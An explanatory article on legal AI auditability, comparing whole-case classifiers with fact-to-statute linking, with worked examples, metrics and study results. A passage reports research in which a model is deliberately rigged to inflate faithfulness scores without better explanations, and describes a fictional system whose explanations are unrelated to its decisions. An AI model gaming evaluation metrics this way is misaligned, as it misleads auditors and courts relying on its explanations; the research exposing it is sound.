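# Does linking each fact to a statute make legal AI decisions easier to audit than classifying the whole case?

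## The two kinds of system and what "auditable" means

Legal judgment prediction (LJP) is the natural language processing task of forecasting a court's decision from a written description of the facts. In criminal cases, the program usually outputs a charge, a penalty and the applicable provisions, which are the numbered rules of a statute, code or treaty (*The Cases LJP Never Sees*, 2026). The survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places LJP among the main uses of AI in law, along with searching for past cases and summarising documents.

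*From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) traces the modern version of the task to 2016, when Aletras and colleagues studied cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained a statistical classifier on counts of short word sequences in the case texts. For a given article of the European Convention on Human Rights, it correctly classified cases as violation or no violation about 79% of the time. Neural networks have since replaced the word counts, and researchers have turned to cases from Chinese, Swiss and Indian courts.

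"Prediction" slightly overstates what the program does, because the cases are over and the program generally reads text from records that exist because a court has already dealt with the matter. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, found that some case descriptions in two widely used collections even name the sections the program is supposed to find. They masked every number in the texts so that their own models could not copy the answer.

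Some legal AI programs read the whole case at once and output labels, while others first record which fact engages which provision. In *Learning Fine-grained Fact-Article Correspondence in Legal Cases*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe an early model of the second kind, trained on Chinese criminal judgments. They make a strong claim about auditing it: "humans can easily verify the results by checking the correspondence".

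### From facts to judgment

In civil-law countries, judges must base their decisions on enacted rules. Ge and colleagues divide this work into three steps. The judge first examines the evidence and settles the facts, then looks for provisions whose conditions match those facts. Finally, the judge applies the provisions to the facts to reach a result, such as a prison term or an amount of compensation.

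The last two steps work because most provisions have the form "if this, then that". Article 232 of China's Criminal Law contains two such pairs. If a person intentionally kills another, the sentence is death, life imprisonment or at least ten years in prison. If the circumstances of the killing are relatively minor, the sentence is three to ten years in prison. Lawyers call the conditions in the "if" part elements, and a provision applies only when the facts satisfy all the elements it requires.

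A whole-case classifier covers the second step, the third, or both, in a single jump. Write the facts of a case as *F*₁, …, *F*ₜ and the candidate provisions as *L*₁, …, *L*ₖ. The classifier is then a function

*C*(*F*₁, …, *F*ₜ) = *S*

where *S* is a set of labels: some of the provisions, or a charge, or a sentence band. The facts go in together and the labels come out together.

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses a typical whole-case classifier. The classifier is LegalBERT, a language model trained on 12 gigabytes of English legal text, fine-tuned on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It condenses each case into one string of numbers, from which it computes a score between 0 and 1 for each of ten Convention articles. A score above the threshold for that article counts as a yes.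 The model accepts only 512 word-pieces at a time, and about 80% of the cases are longer, so the researchers keep the first 256 and the last 256 and drop the middle. A reader who sees only the ten answers can't tell which sentence produced a yes, or whether a decisive paragraph was dropped before the model processed the case.

A fact-level model answers a smaller question many times over. In the notation of Ge and colleagues it is a function

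*M*(*F*ᵢ, *L*ⱼ) = *y*, with *y* equal to 0 or 1

where 1 means that fact *i* engages provision *j*. Run over every pair, it fills in a table with *t* rows and *k* columns. Each 1 in the table is a fact-level link, a recorded claim that this fact engages this provision, and producing such links goes by the name of fact-to-statute alignment.

Taking every column that contains at least one 1 turns the table into a list of provisions for the whole case, but the table can't be reconstructed from that list. If a case has five facts, the answer "this provision applies" is compatible with 2⁵ − 1 = 31 different patterns of links in that column, and the whole-case classifier doesn't reveal which pattern, if any, its answer is based on.

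Both kinds of system take the facts as given. If the court believed a lying witness, the false fact can still be linked to the correct provision, and an auditor who checks only the links will not find the error.

### The forged minute book

Pawar and colleagues reproduce an Indian case that shows how much can depend on one link between a fact and a statute. At a meeting in June 1964, a co-operative bank enrolled a man named Murkute and 94 others as members, but their names did not appear on the list of people entitled to take part in the general meeting. Murkute took the dispute to the registrar of co-operative societies, whose nominee ruled in 1965 that he and the others were members. During that proceeding, somebody produced the bank's minute book. Murkute filed a criminal complaint alleging that the president and the secretary had dishonestly inserted into one of the recorded resolutions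 a clause they knew the board had never passed.

The dataset attaches two sections of the Indian Penal Code to this case. Section 465 punishes forgery with up to two years in prison, and Section 471 punishes anyone who dishonestly uses a forged document as genuine. Section 467 also punishes forgery, so a program that matches words will tend to select it. But that section covers only certain documents: wills, valuable securities, authorities to adopt a son, receipts for money or property, and a few others. A minute book is not among them. The difference matters to the accused because the maximum sentence under Section 467 is life imprisonment.

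The dataset records only the two section numbers for the case as a whole. A fact-level record of the same case might look like this:

| Fact | Section 465 (forgery) | Section 467 (forging a will, security or receipt) | Section 471 (using a forged document) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank enrolled Murkute and 94 others | no | no | no |
| The president and secretary allegedly inserted a clause that they knew the board had not passed | yes | no | yes |
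| Somebody produced the minute book before the registrar's nominee | no | no | yes |

Suppose a program wrongly adds Section 467 to its output. If the output is only a list of three sections, the reviewer has to reread the case and check whether each fact could have led the program to add Section 467. With the table, the reviewer can find the "yes" linking the inserted clause to Section 467, read the section, see that the document isn't one of the special documents it lists, and strike out the link.

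The third row covers section 471, which requires that someone *used* the forged document. The explanation that Pawar and colleagues print for this section bases its claim that the two men "would have used a forged document" on the insertion of the clause. But inserting the clause is the forgery. The use, if there was one, is more naturally the production of the book in the membership dispute, and the case description doesn't identify who produced it. A reviewer who has to point to the fact behind "uses as genuine" will quickly notice that it is missing, while one who reads a fluent paragraph about dishonesty and deception may well not.

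The table is also incomplete, because it includes no reason for the "no" under Section 467. It doesn't show that the missing element is the type of document, and a model could reach the same "no" for a bad reason. A link only connects a fact to a provision, so unless the system also breaks the provision into elements, the reviewer must supply that part of the reasoning.

The record describes allegations in a complaint, not a conviction, so a section "applies" here if it is relevant to what the complaint alleges. Even if a program gets every label right, the labels don't show whether the president and the secretary did what they are accused of.

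### Scoring the output

Researchers score both kinds of system against gold labels, the answers that they treat as correct. Precision is the share of the program's outputs that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the program found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program that outputs Sections 465, 467 and 471 for the minute-book case gets two of its three sections right, so its precision is 2/3, or 0.67. It finds both of the correct sections, so its recall is 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 1 / 1.67 = 0.80. This score is fairly high even though the output exposes two bank officers to a life sentence, because F1 doesn't measure how serious an error's consequences are.

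The same formulas work for links, with table cells in place of sections. They are more informative than plain accuracy because most cells are empty. A program that answered "no" everywhere in the table above would be right in six of the nine cells but miss all three links.

Scores can be averaged across many cases and provisions in two ways. Micro-averaging pools all the decisions, so common provisions dominate the score. Macro-averaging computes a score for each provision and takes the mean, so a rare provision weighs as much as a common one. The classifier that Pawar and colleagues trained had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.486 and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.355 on a collection of Indian cases labelled with 100 sections of the Penal Code. It tended to do worse on sections with few training cases.

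### What an auditor needs

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation of whether something complies with standards fixed in advance. Auditability is whatever makes such an evaluation possible: documentation, traceable data, access to logs, and features of the system's design. According to the paper, a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, though both help.

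A whole-case classifier is auditable by that definition. Verma and colleagues cite the best-known audit of an algorithm in criminal justice, the news organisation ProPublica's study of COMPAS. American courts used this program to estimate the risk of reoffending, and ProPublica reported that it was biased against defendants of colour. An audit for bias compares results across groups of people, so it can rely largely on a long list of inputs and outputs, without explaining why the program gave a particular defendant a particular score.

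The claim about fact-level links is narrower because it concerns a single decision. A decision is auditable in this sense if a reviewer who had no part in it can check how the system reached it and find where it went wrong. Aggregate statistics are of little use to an appeal judge, a court's quality office, or the lawyer whom Pawar and colleagues imagine asking a program why Section 467 is *not* relevant, because each of them needs to audit a particular decision.

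Auditability is easy to confuse with several related properties, of which accuracy is the easiest to distinguish. A system that names the right provisions 96 times in 100 is accurate, but if its workings are hidden, a reviewer can't spot the four errors. An inaccurate system with complete records may be much easier to audit than an accurate one with none.

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which regulates AI in the country's courts, defines auditability, explainability and contestability in its *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). Auditability is the capacity of a system to undergo evaluation of its algorithms, data, design processes or results. Explainability is a clear understanding of how the AI makes its "decisions". Contestability is the possibility of questioning and reviewing the results. The definitions of auditability and explainability include the qualifier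 "whenever technically possible". The English version of the draft (CNJ, 2025) applied that qualifier only to explainability, so the final text is less strict about auditability.

Contestability mainly concerns the person affected by the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes it from recourse. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was correct and wants to know what to change, while someone who contests it thinks it was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that contesting looks backward, to a decision already made, and depends on background conditions such as legal safeguards. So a decision can be contestable without being auditable, and vice versa. For example, a defendant with a right of appeal can contest the output of a program that no one can inspect, and an auditor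 can find the exact error in a case after the deadline for appeal has passed. Some information also helps a person challenge a decision without explaining it, such as the fact that the model was very uncertain about the case.

### Plausible and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

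Suppose a program reads police reports and labels one of them "theft". As its explanation, it highlights the sentence "He put the watch in his pocket and left without paying." Any lawyer would find that explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful because the program was responding to the name of the Harbour Street station in the header. Nearly every report from that station in the training data was a theft case. The label stays the same if the sentence about the watch is deleted, but changes if the header is deleted.

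Suppose the same program highlights the words "Harbour Street". This explanation is implausible, since no one would accept a street name as a legal reason, but it is faithful to what the program did. An auditor should prefer it to the other explanation because it exposes a defect that will produce wrong answers in other cases.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that an offender will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge relies on it in a matter with legal consequences. El Kacemi and colleagues make the same point about human-rights cases, where such an explanation can look like principled reasoning while hiding bias or arbitrariness. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*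 (2025), the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) asks for explanations that people working in the courts can critically verify, and warns against superficial displays of compliance that "mask their real logic".

That is a demanding standard, because readers can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful. They would have to know how the model worked, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement or gold labels, because both measure whether the explanation matches what people think the model *should* have done. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the cited text and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that different tests rest on different assumptions and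 can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness remains an open problem. Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so will misdescribe it for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether an explanation is faithful *enough* for its use.

### The argument in five premises

A fact-level link is an explanation of a particular shape, so it inherits all of this. Spelled out, the argument that links make legal AI decisions easier to audit needs five premises:

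1. A reviewer can read the links.
2. A reviewer can check the links against a standard, such as the text of the provision or the judgement of qualified lawyers.
3. A reviewer can trace a wrong outcome to a wrong or missing link.
4. The outcome depends on the links.
5. Reviewers catch more errors with the links than without them.

Suppose a whole-case classifier decided the outcome, and a second program then filled in a table of links that had no effect on it. The first two premises would still hold. The table would be just as legible, and a criminal lawyer could still mark every cell right or wrong and might even find them all right.

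The fourth premise would fail by definition, and the third would fail as a result. In the minute-book case, the reviewer would still find a "yes" under Section 467 and be correct to strike it out, but the correction would not change the outcome because the classifier did not use the table. Finding this mistake in the law as presented would have some value, but it would not show the reviewer why the system went wrong or whether it will do so again. The outcome could also be wrong when the table is flawless, and the reviewer would then have no faulty link to find.

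The fifth premise might hold even then. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system whose explanations are deliberately unrelated to how it decides. It highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users quickly learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their performance improves. Pawar and colleagues rely on a milder form of this effect when they suggest that users can discard a predicted section if its explanation makes no sense. This stops working once the program can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

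Each premise therefore needs its own evidence. A high F1 score on links supports the second premise but doesn't show that the outcome depends on the links, which is the fourth. An experiment in which reviewers do better with links supports the fifth, but it doesn't establish the fourth either.

The claim also compares linking with whole-case classification, where the reviewer still has the case file and the statute book. Ge and colleagues say that without links, the reviewer has to go through all the facts again for every provision on the list. Links help the reviewer avoid this work when the program wrongly includes a provision, because they show where to look, but a provision it wrongly leaves out has no links to follow. The test cases in the Indian collection average 57 sentences, and there are 100 candidate sections. If each sentence counts as one fact, the full table of facts and sections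 for an average case has 5,700 cells. Nearly all of them are blank, and the reviewer can't tell from the table which blanks are correct and which are missing links.

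## What a reviewer can learn from a whole-case classifier

A whole-case classifier produces no table of links, but a reviewer with access to the program can delete a sentence, run the case again and see whether the output changes. The Indian test cases average 57 sentences, so testing every sentence in a typical case takes about 57 runs and shows which one raises the score for Section 467 the most. Nobody can test a human judge this way. The results are evidence of what the program did, whereas a justification may be well written without being evidence of that.

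But deleting one sentence at a time can miss facts that are stated more than once. If two sentences both describe the forgery, deleting either may leave the score unchanged because the other is still there. Researchers have developed better ways to find the passages behind an output, and ways to score the results.

### From a long case to a label

Most court cases are too long for LegalBERT and similar models to process at once. A hierarchical classifier avoids this limit by working in two stages. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) presents one for cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court's judgments set out the facts in numbered paragraphs, with an average of about 25 per case.

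The first stage turns each paragraph, on its own, into a vector (a list of numbers). Two more layers then mix the vectors so that each also reflects the paragraphs around it. Next, the program takes the highest number at each position across all the vectors, which produces a single vector for the whole case. A final layer converts that vector into a probability for each of 40 Convention articles. Memory limited the model to 50 paragraphs of 256 words each, and the longest case had 259 paragraphs, so even this design drops some text.

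The task was to predict which articles the applicant accused the state of violating, which is easier than predicting the ruling. The classifier reached a micro-averaged F1 of 0.737 on the test cases. Its performance varied a lot by article. On the development data, F1 was 0.859 for the prohibition of torture but only 0.292 for the right to an effective remedy, though the two had similar numbers of training cases. Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that effective-remedy claims often depend on procedural technicalities.

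At the end, a reviewer has 40 probabilities. None of them comes with a paragraph number.

### Finding the words behind a label

A rationale is the part of the text offered as an explanation for a classifier's answer. Researchers have several ways to extract one after the classifier has answered.

Attention weights are the cheapest because the model computes them anyway. Inside the model, each word-piece collects information from the others, and the weights record how much comes from where. It is tempting to read a large weight as a sign of importance. But after a few layers, the vector at one word's position contains information from many other words, so a large weight there doesn't show that the word itself mattered. (Some legal models compute attention against the text of the statute, which is a different design.)

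Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. LIME needs no access to the model's insides. It repeatedly deletes random words, records the output each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results. A word's weight in that sum is its score.

A learned mask gives each word-piece a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps it and 0 replaces it with meaningless filler. A program adjusts these numbers until the kept text is short and the classifier gives the original label when it sees only the kept text, but not when it sees only the discarded text.

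These methods can pick out quite different words. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared three of them on a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Attention came closest to the words that human annotators had marked, with an agreement score of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. But deleting the words that LIME picked reduced the model's confidence more than deleting the words that attention picked. By that measure, LIME was more faithful to the model, even though its choices were less plausible to people.

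### Two scores for an explanation

"That measure" is comprehensiveness, one of two scores that DeYoung and colleagues defined and that researchers still use. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label on the full text *x*. Write *p*(*r*) for the probability it gives that label on the rationale *r* alone, and *p*(*x*∖*r*) for the probability on the text with the rationale removed. Then

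comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*∖*r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r*)

For example, a classifier might give "violation" a probability of 0.90 in a case where guards beat a prisoner, and an extraction method might highlight the paragraph about the beating. If the probability falls to 0.70 without that paragraph, the drop of 0.20 is the comprehensiveness score. If it is 0.80 with only that paragraph, the drop of 0.10 is the sufficiency score. A faithful rationale should have a high comprehensiveness score, because the prediction depends on the highlighted words, and a low sufficiency score, because it depends on little else.

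The raw numbers are hard to compare across cases, because a classifier gives some probability to "violation" even when the text is blank. Suppose that in this example it gives 0.50. The most that any rationale could account for is then the gap between 0.50 and 0.90. Normalised scores express the result as a share of this gap:

normalised sufficiency = (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75

normalised comprehensiveness = (0.90 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.50

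The full formulas also replace negative differences with zero, which has no effect here. Normalising reverses the sufficiency scale, so higher is better on both scores.

### What a legal expert made of the highlights

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) used the normalised scores on a hierarchical LegalBERT and asked a lawyer to assess the highlighted text. They collected new European Court cases because earlier collections had mislabelled many, and used 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The classifier predicted only whether the Court found a violation. Its F1 was 0.77 overall, 0.76 on cases about Article 6 (fair trial) and 0.83 on cases about Article 8 (private and family life).

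Namazov and colleagues tested two extraction methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC learns a mask, with an extra term that favours unbroken stretches of text. ISR compares seven scoring methods, including attention, LIME and random choice. For each case, it keeps the combination of method and length that selects the text whose masking changes the classifier's output the most. They adapted ISR for legal texts by letting it extract several passages per case, each at least five word-pieces long.

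The last two columns below give the classifier's F1 when it received only the highlighted text, and when it received everything else.

| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1, highlights only | F1, highlights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
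| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC is well ahead on both normalised scores, but this is less impressive because it adjusts its mask to achieve almost exactly what they measure. MaRC's highlights also may not carry the classifier's decisions. If they did, the classifier should give the same answers on the highlights as on the full text, and its F1 should stay at 0.77. It falls to 0.58, not far above the F1 on random highlights. With attention, F1 is 0.73, but normalised sufficiency is close to that of random choice.

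For the human evaluation, the researchers took ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under each article. One expert, who knew the article and the outcome but not the Court's reasoning, marked the passages that supported the outcome. A second expert received the passages selected by MaRC, ISR and the first expert, without the rest of the case. The second expert judged whether each set as a whole supported the finding of a violation, and whether it was enough to infer one.

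ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or "000 . 8 . on 28". The expert wrote of the ISR passages from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a Moscow flat: "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all."

The second expert found the first expert's passages far more sufficient than MaRC's, even though they were shorter (3,959 word-pieces across the ten cases, compared with 5,183). The first expert had mostly marked whole paragraphs, which kept the order of events intact. That order often matters in fair-trial cases, because the complaint may be that a court took years to do something.

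With only ten cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 35% to 93% for MaRC and from about 55% to nearly 100% for ISR. The study therefore can't show that MaRC is better than ISR for lawyers. It also covers only two articles and only cases that ended in a violation. The researchers say cost stopped them from analysing more.

A separate weakness is that only one expert applied the guidelines in the main study, so nobody knows how often a second lawyer would have disagreed. Four experts had drafted the guidelines and revised them over twelve pilot decisions. A preliminary round on five other cases offers some reassurance, because its results are consistent with the main study's. In that round, the experts assessed passages one by one, settled each label by majority vote, and judged that 13 of 159 MaRC passages and 8 of 170 ISR passages supported the outcome.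 The researchers later dropped this passage-by-passage test because a single passage conveys so little.

Using language models as a cheaper substitute for the expert didn't solve the problem. Three open-weight models assessed the same 30 sets of passages. The one that agreed most with the expert on whether the passages were sufficient had a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

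The setup was also harsh in one respect, because a reviewer in a court would see the highlights inside the case file and could read the sentence around "stated that, based". That would make the fragments easier to understand, but the reviewer would be supplying the legal reasoning that the highlights lack.

### How a faithful explanation can be useless

The two scores measure only changes in the classifier's probability, not whether the highlighted words form a sentence or give a legal reason. If a classifier responds to dates, paragraph numbers and stray nouns, a perfectly faithful explanation will consist of exactly those. As with the Harbour Street header, such highlights couldn't justify a judgment, but they would give a reviewer a reason not to trust the classifier.

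That reading assumes the fragments influenced the classifier's decision on the original case, which the scores can't guarantee. Researchers compute the scores by deleting words from the case and running the classifier on the remaining text, which is unlike anything in its training data. A drop in confidence may mean that the deleted words mattered, or only that the classifier behaves erratically on incomplete text.

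Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a model can score higher on comprehensiveness, the drop in a label's probability when the rationale is removed, without its explanations improving. They added a detector that recognises whether a text is complete, a bare rationale or a text with its rationale cut out. Complete texts go to the original model, so predictions and explanations stay the same. For a text with the rationale cut out, the program outputs a probability near zero for the original label. If the full text scores 0.7 and the cut text would have scored 0.4, comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to about 0.7.

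On film reviews, this trick raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. It raised the score of randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65, which is higher than any real method that Hsia and colleagues tested on those reviews scored without the trick. They built the detector deliberately, and there is no sign that MaRC exploits anything so obvious. But a method that searches for the mask with the largest effect on the output could find combinations of words that affect the classifier only when most of the text is missing.

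Another way to test a method is to delete its highlights from all the training texts and retrain the classifier. If the highlights mattered, the new classifier should do worse. When Namazov and colleagues tried this, attention did best, and ISR did better than MaRC, although MaRC had done better than ISR on the normalised scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that researchers have measured faithfulness in "several inequivalent ways". A reviewer therefore needs to know which test produced a faithfulness score.

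The score can also change when nothing else relevant does. El Kacemi and colleagues tried to remove social stereotypes from LegalBERT by adding a training penalty that pushed apart the model's representations of opposites such as "honest" and "deceptive" or "competent" and "incompetent". They trained each version five times from different random starting points and explained its outputs with SHAP, a method related to LIME that assigns each word a share of the prediction.

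The penalty didn't make the predictions measurably fairer by gender or ethnicity. Macro-averaged F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.656, within the variation between training runs. But the explanations got worse in all five runs. With the top 5% of word-pieces kept, the sufficiency score (lower is better here) rose from 0.128 to 0.170. Randomly re-pairing the words did about as much damage, so the stereotypes weren't the cause.

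For an auditor, this means that a test of a model's explanations may not hold after the next round of training, even if accuracy stays the same. A change in the explanations is also not evidence of a change in fairness, which the auditor has to measure directly. El Kacemi and colleagues caution that their scores, too, come from masked texts. Consistent with that concern, keeping 1%, 5% or 10% of the word-pieces gave almost identical sufficiency scores for the original model, between 0.128 and 0.129. If the extra words had contributed much to the decision, a tenfold increase should have made some difference.

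### Selecting whole paragraphs

Chalkidis and colleagues had tried to avoid fragments five years before the expert called the ISR passages random words. They considered a paragraph of facts in a European Court judgment a sensible unit for legal reasoning, so their model either selects a whole paragraph or leaves it out. It selects paragraphs before predicting, so the selection is a step in the computation.

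The model gives each paragraph a score between 0 and 1. If the score for paragraph *i* is above 0.5, its mask value *z*ᵢ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The program multiplies each paragraph's vector by its mask value, so that a rejected paragraph contributes only zeros to the vector for the case. A penalty during training keeps the selection at about 30% of the paragraphs:

penalty = | 0.3 − (*z*₁ + … + *z*ₜ) / *t* |

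A second penalty requires the selected paragraphs to predict better than a random selection of about the same size.

Selecting paragraphs barely reduced accuracy. The best version had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.728, against 0.737 for the model that used every paragraph. Its raw sufficiency was 0.040 and its comprehensiveness 0.204. However, the model mixes the paragraph vectors before it selects paragraphs, so a selected paragraph's vector may carry information from a rejected one, as the researchers acknowledge. The prediction therefore probably depends on more than the highlighted paragraphs.

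A lawyer experienced in European Court cases marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 test cases. The researchers compared these with the model's most confident selections, taking as many as the lawyer had marked. The model's output was readable, but the lawyer had marked only 54% of the paragraphs it selected, against 35% for a random selection.

The researchers read the wrong choices and found that the model tended to treat any mention of health problems or medical examinations as support for a torture claim, and any appeal to a higher court as support for a claim of unlawful detention. A reviewer can act on this, for example by checking every torture prediction in which the only selected paragraph is about a doctor's visit. This is the strongest argument for the whole-case classifier, because its rationales exposed a recurring error in terms a lawyer can understand, even though it had no fact-level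 labels to learn from.

### Are paragraph rationales already fact-level links?

The model that Chalkidis and colleagues built has one mask per case, so the value *z*ᵢ shows whether paragraph *i* counts, but not for which article. A model that identified the paragraphs behind each article it predicts would seem to produce fact-level links, even if it were called a whole-case classifier.

*K.I. v. Russia* illustrates a limit of selecting one set of paragraphs for the whole case. Russia detained a man whom Tajikistan wanted extradited, and its courts repeatedly extended his detention. He complained of unlawful detention and of the risk of ill-treatment in Tajikistan. The model selected three paragraphs, all touching on the ill-treatment claim, and predicted only the article on torture. If it had also predicted the article on detention, the same three paragraphs would have been the rationale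 for both, and a reviewer would have had to work out which paragraph supported which article.

Other designs avoid this limitation. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes a method that extracts a separate rationale for every possible label. LIME and SHAP can also score words for one label at a time. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), human experts marked passages in European Court cases separately for each article that the applicant invoked. Applying such a method to whole paragraphs produces a table with a row for each paragraph and a column for each article, the same shape as the table for the minute-book case.

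The objection is right about the form of the tables, and a reviewer who wants to know where to look could use either. But a 1 in a table of links is a claim about the law, which a lawyer can call true or false, whereas a 1 in a table of rationales is a claim that this paragraph raised the model's probability for this label. That claim can be true even if the paragraph is legally irrelevant, as with the doctor's visit. So when a lawyer finds an irrelevant paragraph among the rationales, either the classifier relied on something it shouldn't have or the extraction method picked the wrong paragraph, and the lawyer can't tell which from the table. If a system reads its list of provisions directly off its links, a wrong link is a wrong step in producing that list, so this ambiguity doesn't arise.

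The methods also differ in what a blank means. An empty column of links means that no fact engages the provision. The class-wise method, however, extracts a rationale for every label, including wrong ones, so a rationale for Section 467 would not be evidence that Section 467 applies. A quota can make a model omit relevant facts. In *Knežević v. Croatia*, another detention case, the lawyer marked 10 of the 15 paragraphs as relevant, but the model selected only 5 because its training held it to about 30%. A paragraph may therefore be left unselected just because the model had reached its limit.

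A model can learn to produce legal claims about single paragraphs only if its training data contain such claims. As an easier substitute, Chalkidis and colleagues collected the paragraphs that the Court itself cites in its reasoning ("See paragraphs 2 and 4"). Their lawyer found that these citations missed relevant facts and included others for technical reasons. A model trained on the citations matched the lawyer's choices 51% of the time, compared with 54% for the model trained without them.

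## Models trained to match single facts to articles

Ge and colleagues recruited fifteen lawyers who had specialised in criminal law to annotate 1,189 Chinese criminal cases, recording which articles each stated fact relates to. Their 2021 network is far smaller than current language models, but the study is useful because they trained the same network with and without these links, on the same cases.

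### The corpus

The cases come from China Judgments Online, a public database of court decisions, and cover the crimes of causing a traffic accident (589 cases) and intentional injury (600 cases). A program extracted the part of each judgment that states the facts and split it into sentences, on the assumption that one sentence usually states one fact. The average fact is about 20 words long.

The candidate articles for each crime are all those that appear in the collected judgments, 56 for traffic accidents and 30 for injury. They include general provisions and judicial interpretations (supplementary documents that explain how to apply a law), which most earlier datasets left out. A traffic case in this corpus therefore has about 16 applicable articles on average, compared with about one per case in CAIL2018, a much larger Chinese collection.

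The annotators marked an article as relevant to a fact if any of three conditions held:

1. The fact describes circumstances that match one of the article's premises, the "if" parts.
2. The fact describes conduct after the incident, such as paying compensation, that matches one of the article's conclusions.
3. The article defines something that the fact describes, such as surrender or hit-and-run.

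In this corpus, one matching premise is enough to link a fact to an article, so the facts of the case may not satisfy every element of that article. The link also doesn't record which of the three conditions the annotator relied on. A reviewer who sees "he called the police" linked to an article about surrender still has to read the article to learn whether it defines surrender or reduces the sentence for it.

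Two annotators marked each case, and a third voted on the 2.5% of pairs where they disagreed. The annotation software required some links and blocked others. Annotators who selected the article on surrender also had to select the interpretation that supplements it, and no annotator could select two articles that set different punishments for different acts under the same charge.

The result is 23,306 positive pairs and 362,520 negative ones. These 385,826 pairs fill both tables, which match each of 4,711 traffic facts with 56 articles and each of 4,067 injury facts with 30 articles. Only 6% of the pairs are positive.

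### How the network matches a fact with an article

The multi-level matching network takes one fact and one article, each with a fixed length of 50 words, and outputs the probability that they match. Every word starts as a vector of 128 numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors.

The network first looks for short phrases by convolution. A filter *w* slides along the text and computes one number from each window of *h* neighbouring words:

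*c*ᵢ = *w* · [*x*ᵢ, …, *x*ᵢ₊ₕ₋₁] + *b*

The square brackets mean that the vectors of the words in the window are joined end to end, and *b* is a constant that the network learns. The 128 filters give each position in the text a new vector of 128 numbers, which describes a phrase instead of a word. The next layer applies wider filters to these vectors to cover longer phrases. The network keeps the vectors from every level because a detail that is clear in a two-word phrase can disappear in a longer one.

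At each level, the network then compares the two texts. Let *X* contain the fact's vectors, one row per position, and let *Y* contain the article's. Their product is the correlation matrix:

*R* = *X Y*ᵀ

The entry *R*ᵢⱼ tends to be large when position *i* of the fact and position *j* of the article have similar vectors. From this matrix the network computes attention weights in both directions:

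αᵢⱼ = exp(*R*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*R*ᵢₖ)

βᵢⱼ = exp(*R*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*R*ₖⱼ)

For each position in the fact, α spreads a total weight of 1 over the article. For each position in the article, β spreads a total weight of 1 over the fact. The network adds up the β weights to get an overall weight for each position in the fact, and uses these to compute a weight for each position in the article:

*v*ᵢ = Σⱼ βᵢⱼ

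ωⱼ = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ αᵢⱼ

Suppose the fact contains only the words "police" and "evening", and the article only "surrender" and "punishment". The correlation is 2 between "police" and "surrender" and 0 for the other three pairs. Then "police" has an overall weight of 0.88 + 0.50 = 1.38, and "evening" has 0.12 + 0.50 = 0.62. In the article, "surrender" has a weight of 1.53 and "punishment" 0.47, so "surrender" counts about three times as much in the next step. Ge and colleagues give a real example in which "call the police" is matched with "voluntary surrender" in this way.

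They put the final weights on the article because its wording is fixed, while descriptions of facts vary from case to case. When they put the weights on the fact instead, F1 on links fell from 0.899 to 0.886 for traffic and from 0.914 to 0.874 for injury.

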